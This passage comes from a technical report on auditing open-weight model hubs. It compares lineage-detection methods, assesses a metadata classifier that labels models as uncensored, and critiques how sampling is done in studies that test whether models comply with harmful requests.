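modelDNA can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merge. Most merging methods produce a weighted sum of the parents' weights, or something close to it. The samples come from the same positions in every model, so the merge's sample y should be the same weighted sum of the parents' samples x₀, x₁ and so on. Fitting the proportions directly does not work well, because the parents are usually fine-tunes of one base model and their weights are almost identical. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore require the proportions to add up to one, which lets them work with differences from a reference model x₀, usually the shared base:

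y − x₀ ≈ Σ βᵢ(xᵢ − x₀)

Each difference xᵢ − x₀ shows what one round of fine-tuning changed. Separate rounds usually change the weights in quite different directions, so researchers can tell their contributions apart.

To decide whether a model is a merge, the tool calculates how much of the best single parent's error is removed by fitting a mixture of parents instead. Almost any mixture fits slightly better than a single parent, so a good fit does not prove that the model is a merge. An exact merge scores close to 100 percent, while an ordinary fine-tune with an irrelevant second candidate scores about 25 percent, so the tool reports a merge only at 30 percent or more.

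For NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, a merge of two fine-tunes of Mistral's model, the mixture removed 78 percent of the error, and the proportions recovered for each layer closely followed its maker's published recipe. For Monarch-7B, the published proportions were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But it labelled this case ambiguous because the mixture removed only 22 percent of the error. Two of the parents were very similar, and the merging method had added random noise.

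The user has to name the candidate parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out the true parent of another model, AlphaMonarch-7B, the tool gave one of the model's grandparents a weight of 0.44, which reflected shared ancestry rather than the merge recipe. If the list of candidates is complete, an auditor could use the method on a merge such as Konstanta-7B to check whether its compliance rate reflects the share that came from its uncensored parent.

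### Judging from outputs alone

Auditors can use output tests when they can query a model but cannot see its weights, for instance when a company runs a renamed model inside an application. These tests can also compare models with different architectures.

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) compared the first token that models produce after short random prompts. Their similarity score is the share of prompts on which two models choose the same token. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the tester needs a set of control models that are not ancestors of the suspected derivative. The tester identifies a candidate as the parent only if the suspected derivative agrees with it significantly more often than with every control and every other candidate.

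Nikolić and colleagues tried this test on more than 600 popular Hugging Face models, divided into a set of models with 1 to 4 billion weights and a larger, more varied set of smaller models. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95 percent of the parents the test named were correct, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the true parent links. They compiled the second set automatically and checked its family relationships less thoroughly, so some of the test's apparent errors may be mistakes in the recorded relationships.

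More prompts increased the share of links found but lowered the share of named parents that were correct. With enough data, even a small similarity becomes statistically significant, and models trained on similar text can be similar for that reason alone. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10 percent of the parents named in the more varied set were correct.

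In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) replaced free text with multiple-choice questions so that differences in wording would not matter. For each possible parent, they searched 3,000 questions for 40 on which that model confidently chooses the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, while an unrelated model rarely chooses it. Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared correct answers, which any capable model may give. In one example, a derivative gave the parent's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model gave it to 10. The auditor needs the parent's token probabilities to choose the questions, but needs only text from the suspected derivative.

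Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models. Of these pairs, 98 were related. Stemma found 87.8 percent of the related pairs when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1 percent of the unrelated ones. Zhang and colleagues count distilled models as related, whereas the independence tests count them as unrelated, so the two kinds of test can disagree about a pair without either being wrong.

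They also tested the method of Nikolić and colleagues on the same pairs. Its AUC, the probability that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one, was only 0.556, barely better than the 0.5 for guessing, mainly because many suspects received their questions in a chat format while the original base models received plain text. When every model received plain text, the AUC rose to 0.988, ahead of Stemma's 0.965, although Stemma still found more related pairs at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. An auditor can therefore use the simpler test when they control the prompt format, but they usually can't control it when testing a finished application.

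Neither test shows which model descends from which. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, November 2026) introduced TRACE, a method that does. The auditor gives each model a question with its answer and measures the probability the model assigns to that answer. Fine-tuning on a task raises this probability for the task's training examples, and later descendants mostly keep the increase.

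Let δ be the average change in log probability per token for a given task, going from possible parent f to model m. If f is the true parent, only the task used in the last round of fine-tuning should show a large increase. The main version of TRACE therefore scores each link as

s(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|)

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest changes and δ_min is the lowest. Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model on mathematics and then fine-tunes the result on translation, and each round raises log probability by 0.5 on its own task. The link from the mathematics model to the translation model scores 0.5. The link from the base model straight to the translation model scores 0, because both tasks improved. The reversed link, from the translation model to the mathematics model, scores −0.5. The method then finds the tree with the highest total score.

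Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine models each. TRACE identified 74 percent of parents when they used the actual training examples, but only 56 percent when they used other examples of the same tasks. Assuming that every model came directly from the base model was right 32 percent of the time. On trees that started from Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE without the actual training examples identified 23 percent of parents, compared with 33 percent for this assumption. A simple comparison of weights found every link in the trees, but not which of the two linked models was the parent.

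| Method | What the auditor needs | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Next tokens from the suspect, possible parents and controls | Over 600 models | 90–95% of named parents correct; 80–90% of links found |
| Stemma | Text from the suspect; token probabilities from the possible parent | 770 pairs from 56 models | 87.8% of related pairs found, with 1% false alarms |
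| TRACE | Answer probabilities from every model; the base model and the fine-tuning tasks | 25 purpose-built trees | 74% of parents correct with training examples, 56% without |

TRACE also assumes that the tree has no missing models and no merges. These conditions could hold when a company checks a contractor's work. They would not hold for lantern-7b, because only its maker knows what data went into it.

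### False links and missed links

Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst error a lineage tool can make, and accept more missed links to avoid it. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn of legal and reputational harm, and advise against using a score as the only basis for a claim. Nikolić and colleagues describe harm from both kinds of error. A company may withdraw or retrain a sound model because of a false link, or keep using a derivative of a base model with a known flaw because of a missed one.

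In a safety audit, missing a link between two models often does little harm. If the auditor does not notice that the quantized copy of lantern-7b comes from lantern-7b, they count one altered model as two and may spend time testing both. A false link can do more harm, because the auditor may apply a reassuring test result to a model that nobody has tested. A lower threshold for declaring a link makes sense when the aim is to find every copy of a model known to be dangerous, because a false link then leads to one extra test, while a missed link leaves a dangerous copy in circulation.

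False links also make up a larger share of the results when true links are rare. Suppose an auditor searches 100,000 undocumented models for derivatives of one base model, and 1,000 of them are derivatives. With Stemma's error rates, the auditor would find 878 of the derivatives and, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, wrongly flag 990 unrelated models. More than half of the reported links would be false. A second test based on weights could remove most of the false links.

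### The cost of covering a whole hub

A hub with 3.2 million repositories has about 5.1 trillion pairs. Horwitz and colleagues timed MoTHer as it calculated distances among 10,000 simulated models, using a single layer of a small image model. It took five minutes on an ordinary processor and 35 seconds on a graphics processor. The time grows with the square of the number of models, so 3.2 million models would take about a year on the ordinary processor or about six weeks on the graphics processor. Storing the distances would take some 20 terabytes. Language models have larger layers and would take longer.

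Collecting the data also takes a long time. At two minutes per model, modelDNA would need about 12 years to fingerprint the hub with one connection, or six to seven weeks with a hundred. By comparison, installing every model would take 61 years.

Most of the 5.1 trillion comparisons are unnecessary. Comparing each model only with modelDNA's 37 base models would take about 118 million comparisons. This would usually identify the base model, but it would fail for any model whose base is not on the list. It would not identify the immediate parent, which researchers could then look for by comparing models within each family. Output tests are harder to scale up. Stemma takes 38 seconds to check a suspect against one possible parent, so checking 3.2 million models against a single base model would take nearly four years on the same hardware, not counting installation.

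None of these papers reports a run on a whole hub. The largest test used Nikolić and colleagues' set of about 600 models, and modelDNA's public family tree has 55. Horwitz and colleagues map about 63,000 models in their *Atlas*, but they rely on declared parents and write that weight-based methods cannot yet handle a real hub at full scale.

Checking a sample of models is already practical. An auditor could fingerprint 1,000 models in about 33 hours over one connection, then check each declared parent against the weights.

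## Labelling thousands of models from their metadata

Fine-tuning can remove a parent model's safeguards, so knowing a model's parent is not enough to tell whether the model refuses harmful requests. Running every model to check would cost too much, so Lin and colleagues built UFinder, a classifier that labels models as censored or uncensored based on their documentation and their declared links to other models and datasets. It labelled 11,598 of 17,104 models uncensored.

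### The graph behind UFinder

UFinder builds a graph whose nodes are the 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets associated with them. Links run from a parent to anything made from it, such as by fine-tuning, merging, compression, abliteration or plain re-uploading. Datasets have parents too, because people merge and filter them and generate new ones with language models. The graph covers only a small part of the hub. *HuggingGraph* (Rahman, Gao and Ji, 2025) mapped 402,654 models and datasets, about 22 times as many.

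UFinder also uses each node's text. A model's text includes its model card, the parents and datasets the card names, and the architecture and parent name in its configuration file. A separate language model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, converts the text into 4,096 numbers, so similar texts get similar numbers. UFinder then adds a marker that distinguishes models from datasets.

ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B shows how links to a model's training data and parent can help label it. Its page, Hugging Face's *ToxicHermes*, does not mention refusals. It carries the tags "dpo" and "rlhf", which refer to methods of training a model on preferences between answers. These methods reinforce whichever answers the training data mark as better. Developers often use them to teach refusals, but they can also teach a model to give harmful answers, so the tags alone could mislead. The page also names the training dataset,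 toxic-dpo-v0.1, and the parent, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B. Lin and colleagues consider both uncensored and infer that ToxicHermes is too. When they ran the model, it answered 51 of 55 harmful requests.

This case is easier than most because "toxic" appears in the names of both the model and the dataset. Only 637 of the 11,598 models labelled uncensored list any training dataset.

### How a label spreads from known neighbours

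The simplest way to use the links is label propagation. The researcher gives each node with a known label a value, say 1 for uncensored and 0 for censored. Each remaining node gets the average of its neighbours' values, and the calculation repeats until the values stop changing. A model with two uncensored neighbours and one censored neighbour would get 0.67, so the method would label it uncensored.

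Label propagation works well only if neighbours usually share a label. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) measures this with the homophily ratio, the share of links that join two nodes with the same label. On a model hub, the ratio depends on how people make derivatives. Lin and colleagues tested 12 uncensored models made by each of four methods, along with their parents.

| Method | Models labelled uncensored | Average compliance rate of the 12 tested | Average compliance rate of their parents |
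|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 8,647 | 68% | 72% |
| Training or fine-tuning | 1,620 | 78% | 21% |
| Merging | 744 | 66% | 62% |
| Abliteration | 548 | 68% | 13% |

A compressed copy behaves much like its parent, so it can safely take the parent's label. Abliteration usually turns a censored parent into an uncensored derivative, and fine-tuning on harmful data often does the same. Copying labels from parent to derivative therefore tends to fail for models whose safeguards have been removed, which are the ones auditors most need to label correctly.

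It also ignores the text on the model's page. A graph neural network, by contrast, combines each node's features with those of its neighbours. UFinder uses a version called GATv2, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. For a node v and a neighbour u with features hᵥ and hᵤ, it first calculates a score:

eᵥᵤ = aᵀ LeakyReLU(W₁[hᵥ ‖ hᵤ])

The symbol ‖ means that the two lists of numbers are joined end to end. W₁ and a contain weights that the network learns from labelled examples, and LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged while shrinking negative ones. The network then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the neighbours' features:

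αᵥᵤ = exp(eᵥᵤ) / Σₖ exp(eᵥₖ)

h′ᵥ = Σᵤ αᵥᵤ W₂hᵤ

If the toxic dataset had a score of 2 for ToxicHermes and the parent model a score of 1 (invented figures), their weights would be 0.73 and 0.27. The dataset would then contribute nearly three times as much to the result as the parent.

In the original graph attention network, a was applied before LeakyReLU. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, proved that this makes every node rank the same neighbours in the same order. A well-known chat model would outrank a given dataset for all the chat model's derivatives, although the chat model is very informative about a quantized copy and much less so about an abliterated one. GATv2 removes this restriction. Brody and colleagues also found that it copes better with false links, which is useful on a hub where some declared parents are wrong.

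The weights matter less for UFinder than the formula might suggest. A node with one neighbour gives it a weight of 1 whatever the score, and most compressed copies have a single parent. (Many implementations also count each node as its own neighbour, which would leave two weights to learn.)

Finally, UFinder converts the result into a probability for each label and picks the most probable. It has no "unknown" label, so it picks one whether the probability is 51 percent or 99 percent. If someone added lantern-7b to the graph, UFinder would label it censored or uncensored even though it would have no description or declared links. Lin and colleagues report that UFinder mislabelled OrpoLlama-3-8B-instruct-uncensored as censored because it had neither a description nor links. The model's name indicates the correct label, but UFinder's listed features don't include repository names.

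### Scores against tags and descriptions

Lin and colleagues trained and tested UFinder on 1,218 uncensored and 1,218 censored models. They took 352 of the uncensored models from a directory of such models and randomly selected the other 866 from those tagged "Uncensored". The censored models came from companies and other official organisations, and two professionals had agreed that their descriptions claimed some form of safety training. The researchers trained UFinder on four fifths of the models and tested it on the remaining fifth, then repeated this with a different fifth each time until every model had been in a test set.

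The researchers compared UFinder with a search for uncensoring terms, label propagation, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a language model given each model's metadata and a definition of "uncensored".

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| UFinder | 98.85% | 98.86% |
| Label propagation | 89.18% | 86.94% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 88.29% | 85.43% |
| Keyword matching | 82.60% | 74.18% |

Keyword matching almost certainly found nearly all the uncensored models, despite its reported recall of 74.18 percent, but it also flagged about half of the censored ones. Recall is practically equal to accuracy in every row, which suggests that the figures are averages over the censored and uncensored groups. If so, keyword matching labelled about 99.6 percent of one group correctly and 49 percent of the other. The first must be the uncensored group, because at least 866 of its 1,218 models had the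 tag "Uncensored".

A card can contain a search term for innocent reasons. EleutherAI, the research group behind GPT-Neo, warns on that model's card that the training data contained "lewd" language, and "lewd" is one of the 15 terms.

The comparison also doesn't show how much the links contributed, because UFinder learned from labelled examples while keyword matching and the language model did not. A fairer test would have included a classifier trained on the same text without the links. Removing all the datasets from the graph lowered UFinder's accuracy on models from 98.85 to 98.32 percent, a difference of only about 13 models out of 2,436. Replacing GATv2 with the original attention network made a difference of about six models.

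A more basic problem is that nobody ran the 2,436 models to check whether they refused harmful requests. The correct answers came from tags, a directory and descriptions, and UFinder used much of the same material. Its score therefore partly measures how closely it matches a careful reader's conclusions from the documentation. If a card falsely listed safety training, the annotators and UFinder could make the same mistake, and the test would count it as a success. The two professionals agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but this shows only that they read the cards in the same way.

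The labelled models were also unusually clear cases. One group advertised that they lacked safeguards, and the other came from official organisations that described the models' safety training. A classifier could score well by learning to distinguish a company's model card from a hobbyist's. Many of the remaining 14,668 models fit neither description. Copies of one model may also have made the test easier, because their cards often share text. Lin and colleagues do not report keeping copies out of the test set when close relatives were in the training set.

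### Popular models that never had safeguards

The most downloaded models that UFinder labelled uncensored include Mistral-7B-v0.1 and three GPT-Neo models, none of which ever had safeguards to remove. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.1* confirms that the model has no moderation mechanisms.

The second most downloaded entry, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, is also an official release, though a less obvious case because it is fine-tuned to follow instructions. In *Mistral 7B Instruct v01*, Mistral likewise states that the model has no moderation mechanisms. Together with GPT-J-6B, these official releases account for about 35 percent of all downloads of the 11,598 models.

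These labels are correct under Lin and colleagues' broad definition, but they would be wrong in a count of models whose safeguards someone removed. UFinder gives those models the same label as models that meet only the broad definition. An auditor would need a third label, and training examples for it, to separate them.

### The behavioural check

Lin and colleagues also ran some of the models. They sent 55 harmful prompts, five from each of 11 categories, to 84 models that UFinder had labelled uncensored and 22 that it had labelled censored. The average compliance rate was 69.29 percent for the uncensored models and 23.12 percent for the censored ones. (The censored percentages for individual categories fit 28 models better than 22, perhaps because some parents counted more than once.)

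GPT-4o rated the responses for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the uncensored models' responses an average of 4.24 and the censored models' responses 1.94. This large gap clearly shows that UFinder's labels are related to the models' behaviour, and it is much better evidence than the scores against metadata.

The researchers state that the test confirmed that all 84 models were uncensored, but they do not give the compliance rate a model had to reach. The average of 69 percent does not show that every model was uncensored, because it would be the same if 58 models answered 90 percent of the prompts and the other 26 answered 23 percent, the average for censored models.

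The method of detecting refusals may also have made uncensored models seem to refuse less often than they did. The researchers recognised refusals by 227 phrases, which they took from scripts that dataset makers use to delete refusals. A model trained on data cleaned with such a script has seen few examples of these phrases. If it refused in different words, the test would count the refusal as an answer. The harmfulness scores reduce this concern, since a refusal should score low on them.

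### What 84 successes can establish

If the 84 models were a random sample and all were indeed uncensored, the rule of three would give an upper limit on UFinder's error rate. Under this rule, when n random trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which here is 3/84, or 3.6 percent. The rule works because, if a share p of the labels were wrong, a random sample of 84 would contain no wrong label with probability (1 − p)⁸⁴, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3.5 percent. Applied to 11,598 models, the limit would mean at most about 410 wrong labels.

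But the rule requires a simple random sample, and the 84 models were not one. Lin and colleagues drew 12 models for each of the four production methods, 48 in all, and then added their parents, which accounted for the other 36 uncensored models. A compressed copy and its parent behave so similarly that testing both provides little more information than testing one.

Drawing equal numbers from the four groups also gave their models very different chances of selection, from about 1 in 46 for an abliterated model to about 1 in 720 for a compressed one. This hardly affects the average compliance rate, which is still about 69 percent when the groups in the table are weighted by size, but it matters much more for the error rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, points out that the rule of three also applies to subgroups.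 The rule is too rough for a sample of only 12 compressed models, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 22 percent for their error rate. Up to 1,900 of the 8,647 compressed models could therefore be mislabelled without contradicting the test. The true number is probably far lower, because these models inherit their behaviour from parents that are often better documented.

Another 230 models could not have been among the 48 because annotators could not tell how they were made. These models have some of the worst documentation, so UFinder is more likely to be wrong about them.

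The test provides even less evidence about uncensored models that UFinder missed. The researchers tested only 22 of the 5,506 models that UFinder labelled censored, and they chose those 22 as parents of uncensored models instead of sampling at random.

### Errors that grow with scale

False positives matter more when researchers run a classifier on the whole hub instead of a list of likely candidates. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) explains why accuracy is a poor measure when one group is rare. If 1 percent of models were uncensored, a program that labelled every model censored would be 99 percent accurate without identifying any of the uncensored models.

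The effect on a measured share follows from a formula in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), a study of harmful content on Pinterest:

measured share = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Here θ is the true share, r is the classifier's recall, and f is its false positive rate, the share of censored models that it wrongly labels uncensored. UFinder's test results imply an r of about 98.9 percent and an f of about 1.15 percent. If 1 percent of the hub's models were uncensored, UFinder would flag 2.1 percent, and more than half of those would be false positives. False positives were much less of a problem among the 17,104 candidates, because most of them were probably uncensored.

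An auditor who knows r and f can solve the formula for the true share:

θ = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. It recovers the true share of 1 percent from a measured share of 2.1 percent, but it is very sensitive to f when uncensored models are rare. If f were 2 percent, the same measured share would imply a true share of only about 0.1 percent. Rates from UFinder's well-documented test models are therefore a poor basis for correcting a hub-wide result.

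If UFinder wrongly labels an original model, the copies linked to it in the graph will often get the same wrong label. In the 10a Labs census, huihui-ai's originals had more than nine copies each on average, so one mistake could produce ten wrong labels. Labelling more models does not average out this kind of error.

A download-weighted result can also depend heavily on the label of one popular model. Mistral-7B-v0.1 accounts for 11 percent of the total downloads of the 11,598 entries, while an average entry accounts for less than 0.01 percent. Changing the label of Mistral-7B-v0.1 would shift the result more than changing the labels of a thousand average entries.

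Average error rates do not reveal these patterns. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) examined language models that label online conversations and found that agreement with human labels did not show whether the errors distorted the results. Correcting for average error rates did not remove the distortion either. The paper recommends checking a sample stratified by the structure under study. For a model hub, that means stratifying by at least the assigned label and popularity.

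### A random check by label and popularity

An auditor could divide the 17,104 models into four groups by UFinder's label and by whether they have more than 10,000 downloads, then test 100 random models from each group. A model would count as uncensored if its compliance rate reached a threshold fixed in advance. About 917 of the models labelled uncensored have more than 10,000 downloads. In the table, the figure of 1,000 for models labelled censored with more than 10,000 downloads is an assumption, and the test results are invented.

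| UFinder's label | Downloads | Models in group | Uncensored among 100 tested | Estimated uncensored models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored | Over 10,000 | 917 | 90 | 825 |
| Uncensored | 10,000 or fewer | 10,681 | 95 | 10,147 |
| Censored | Over 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 50 |
| Censored | 10,000 or fewer | 4,506 | 20 | 901 |

Each estimate is the size of the group multiplied by the share of tested models found to be uncensored. The estimates add up to about 11,920 uncensored models, with a 95 percent margin of error of roughly 580. UFinder's precision would be 95 percent, since 10,972 of the 11,598 models it labelled uncensored were uncensored. Its recall would be 92 percent, since it found 10,972 of the 11,920. Most of the models it missed would be obscure ones it had labelled censored, and the behavioural check tested very few models from that group.

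Stratifying by poor labels, like stratifying by unreliable download counts, would make the estimate less precise but would not bias it. Wei and colleagues found in simulations that stratifying by a classifier's output is an efficient way to estimate recall, which otherwise requires a very large number of human labels.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns that correcting only the labels of the tested models can leave the bias from the remaining automatic labels in place. In the example, the auditor would remove 15 models from the uncensored total and add 25, for a new total of 11,608. That is more than 300 below the estimate from the full sample, because the label errors among the 16,704 untested models would remain.

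The auditor can also use UFinder's probabilities instead of its final labels. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, by Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), describes a general method for this. The method averages the automatic scores over all the models, then adds the average difference between test result and score for the models in the random sample. Doing this separately in each group can narrow the margin of error considerably, because an automatic system may be reliable for one kind of model and poor for another.

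To estimate the download-weighted share, the auditor should test all the most popular models, as in the earlier stratified example. Dobi and colleagues instead select each item with a probability based on both its views and a risk score, then correct for the unequal probabilities with a version of the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator. On a hub, the auditor should group models without a description or links separately, and treat copies of one original as a cluster rather than as independent evidence. GPT-5's labels in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* would need the same kind of check.

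Installing 400 models at ten minutes each would take one machine less than three days. By comparison, the two professionals who reviewed the censored models for UFinder's test set spent five days reading descriptions.

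## Running tests on a small chosen sample

Researchers have to run a model to find out whether it refuses harmful requests, and most groups can run a few dozen at most. They therefore use a series of filters, often called a funnel, to narrow thousands of candidates to a short list. The filters determine how far the test results apply to the untested models.

### From 8,608 repositories to 20 models

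*Uncensored AI in the Wild*, by Bahrad Sokhansanj of Drexel University, began with the 8,608 repositories its keyword search found. Sokhansanj kept models that people could run locally and that appeared to be modified, and dropped versions in a format for Apple computers because they mostly duplicated others. Within each base family, such as Llama or Qwen, a script ranked the remaining models by number of weights, with extra credit for releases from the past six months. It kept the top model in each family as the "best representative", and the highest-ranked of these were to make up the final 20. Sokhansanj added five unmodified models from the original developers as controls.

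Each model received 50 harmful prompts. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, drafted them, and Sokhansanj edited them by hand. He avoided well-known test sets because makers of uncensored models might have trained on them. The requests range from a phishing script to a poem in favour of Tibetan independence, and about half concern Chinese regulations. A different mix would have changed the average.

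The modified models had an average compliance rate of 80.0 percent, compared with 19.2 percent for the controls. For prompts asking for harmful instructions, the rate rose from almost nothing to more than 75 percent. The control with the highest rate was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, at 39 percent. (Fifty prompts cannot produce a rate of 39 percent, but 19 out of 49 rounds to it, so one prompt may have dropped out.)

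### Checking the automated judge

GPT-5 sorted the responses into six categories, and Sokhansanj counted both partial and full compliance as compliance. To check the labels, Sokhansanj classified 300 randomly chosen responses by hand and compared the results with classifications by five language models.

| Judge | Agreed with Sokhansanj on whether the model complied | Chose the same one of the six categories |
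|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97.3% | 85.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.3% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 89.0% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.3% | 57.3% |

GPT-5 chose the same category as Sokhansanj for 298 of the 300 responses. That agreement is remarkably high for a scheme that separates vague answers from full ones. One person supplied all the human labels, and Sokhansanj does not report whether they saw GPT-5's verdicts first. A second, independent annotator would make the check much stronger.

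An earlier version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* used the DeepSeek judge on the same 25 models and reported averages of 74.1 and 18.8 percent. The average for modified models rose by six points in the later version, probably mostly because of the change of judge.

Sokhansanj counted nonsense and technical errors as non-compliance, but *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that a missing answer is not a refusal. This choice had little effect on Sokhansanj's results, because only 3.2 percent of the modified models' responses were errors or nonsense. Excluding them would raise the average compliance rate to about 83 percent. Lin and colleagues' phrase-matching test counted nonsense as compliance, which biased its results in the opposite direction.

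### Whether 20 models can represent thousands

Sokhansanj calls the results indicative rather than exhaustive, but conflates two kinds of sample by also arguing that systematic selection across families, sizes and formats supports generalising the results to the wider ecosystem.

In a probability sample, the researcher selects models at random, and every model on the list has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The researcher can then calculate how far the sample average is likely to fall from the average for the whole list. In a purposive sample, the researcher picks models for their characteristics. Sokhansanj's sample is purposive, even though a script applied the criteria. It therefore provides no basis for calculating a margin of error, and generalising from it requires an argument that the chosen models behave like the rest.

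The chosen models differ from the rest in several ways that could affect compliance. The table sorts them by the family of their original weights and compares them with the 7,692 repositories that Sokhansanj assigned to a family group. The compliance rates come from the earlier version, which lists a score for every model.

| Family | Share of repositories | Models tested | Average compliance rate |
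|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 57% | 4 | 56% |
| Qwen | 23% | 11 | 77% |
| Gemma | 7% | 0 | – |
| Mistral | 4% | 3 | 87% |
| Phi | 3% | 0 | – |
| Other | 6% | 2 | 78% |

More than half of the tested models descend from Qwen, while Llama, the largest family, is badly underrepresented and has the lowest average. Weighting each tested family by its number of repositories would lower the overall average from 74 to about 64 percent. This figure is also unreliable because it depends mostly on four Llama derivatives, whose rates range from 35 to 84 percent. The published rule of keeping one model per family doesn't explain why the list includes eleven from Qwen.

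The tested models are also unusually large. The most common size in the dataset is 8.1 billion weights, but every tested model has at least 14 billion, and 13 of the 20 have 32 billion or more. Sokhansanj concludes that size did not affect how well the modifications worked. The tests support this only for models with 14 to 70 billion weights, and most people with an ordinary laptop would choose a smaller model.

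The 20 models also don't reflect what people download. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads across 1,303 accounts. The top five accounts had 60.6 percent of the downloads, and the top twenty had 85.8 percent. (The abstract attributes the 60 percent to the top 5 percent of accounts, but five accounts are only 0.4 percent of the total.) One of the five, mradermacher, published seven of the tested models. The other four, which together had 39 percent of the downloads, published none.

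The 80 percent is therefore an unweighted average over 20 mostly large models, each tested on about 50 prompts and scored by GPT-5. It does not mean that 80 percent of uncensored models work, or that someone who downloads one has an 80 percent chance of getting an answer. It also does not measure whether the answers would help anyone do harm.

The tests are still good evidence for the more modest claim that makers who advertise that they have removed safeguards often succeed, at least with larger models. In the earlier version, 19 of the 20 modified models complied more often than any control. A single model that answers nearly everything is also enough to show that such models are publicly available.

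Twenty models drawn at random from the 8,608 would have supported the broader conclusion and taken no more compute to test, since most would have been smaller. If their rates had varied as much as those in the earlier version, which had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, the 95 percent margin of error would have been about 8 points. The actual margin would probably have been wider, because the list includes role-play models that may never have lost their tendency to refuse requests.

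### What other selection rules favour

Selecting models by their documentation produces a very different sample. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) developed a patch that restores safeguards and needed public fine-tunes to test it on. They began with about 2,700 derivatives tagged as coming from four small base models, and a keyword filter reduced these to about 1,300. A language model then checked whether each model card described the task, the training method, the dataset and any safety considerations. They reviewed the best-documented cards by hand, chose a varied set, and kept the two families for which they had a suitable original to compare with, leaving 14 models including the originals.

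Han and Takahashi acknowledge that their sample is not random and favours well-documented models. The hypothetical lantern-7b, for example, could not have reached the final list because it has no model card. This bias could matter a lot in a safety audit, because makers who describe their training data carefully may also have tested their models more carefully.

A third approach is to choose models from what the hub shows its visitors. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined Spaces, web applications hosted on Hugging Face that let people use a model without installing it. Investigators took the image-editing Spaces that the hub's default ranking listed as most relevant on 25 June 2026 and identified the models behind them. They then prompted each model to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven of the top nine did so.

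This rule suits an investigation of what an ordinary visitor is likely to find, but the result depends on a ranking that Hugging Face controls and can change. It doesn't provide an estimate for image-editing models in general. A single prompt can show that a model is able to produce the image, but not that it is unable to, because different wording might succeed. In August, AI Forensics ran an automated version of the test on Spaces, so an audit of this kind can cover more than nine models.

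Researchers can also identify common training recipes on a hub and train their own models with them, instead of testing uploaded models. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) started with 834,963 models on Hugging Face and kept those tagged as using adapters or similar lightweight methods. The researchers identified the five most common base families, tuning methods and datasets, and trained their own models with them. This let them change one component at a time, but their results cover only typical recipes, not the unusual datasets that some makers use.

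| Study | Starting point | Models run | What the selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | 8,608 repositories | 20 and 5 controls | Large, recent models |
| Han and Takahashi | About 2,700 tagged derivatives | 14 | Well-documented small models |
| AI Forensics | The hub's ranking of image-editing Spaces | 9 | Models that visitors see first |
| *Efficiency vs. Alignment* | 834,963 models | The researchers' own fine-tunes | Common training recipes |

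### Why models of one family are not independent

Testing more models helps less if they come from the same few families. Derivatives of one base model start with the same weights and safety training, so their compliance rates tend to be similar. Original releases from the same developer also resemble each other. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 open-weight models, found that tendencies to refuse or comply were stable within families across generations and sizes.

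The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar models in the same family are. It is the share of total variation that comes from differences between families. If ρ is 0, two models from one family are no more alike than two from different families, and if it is 1, all models in a family behave identically.

Suppose a researcher tests m models from each family, and the compliance rates have variance σ². The variance of one family's total is mσ² for the models taken separately, plus m(m − 1)ρσ² because each pair tends to vary together. Dividing the sum by mσ², the value for independent models, gives the design effect:

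design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of independent models that would give an equally precise average. It equals the number of models divided by the design effect. With 1,000 models in ten families of 100 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so the average is about as precise as one from 33 independent models.

Adding more models from the same ten families would hardly help. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches a limit equal to the number of families divided by ρ (10 / 0.3, or about 33.3). Testing ten models from each of 100 families would give an effective sample size of about 270 with the same 1,000 tests.

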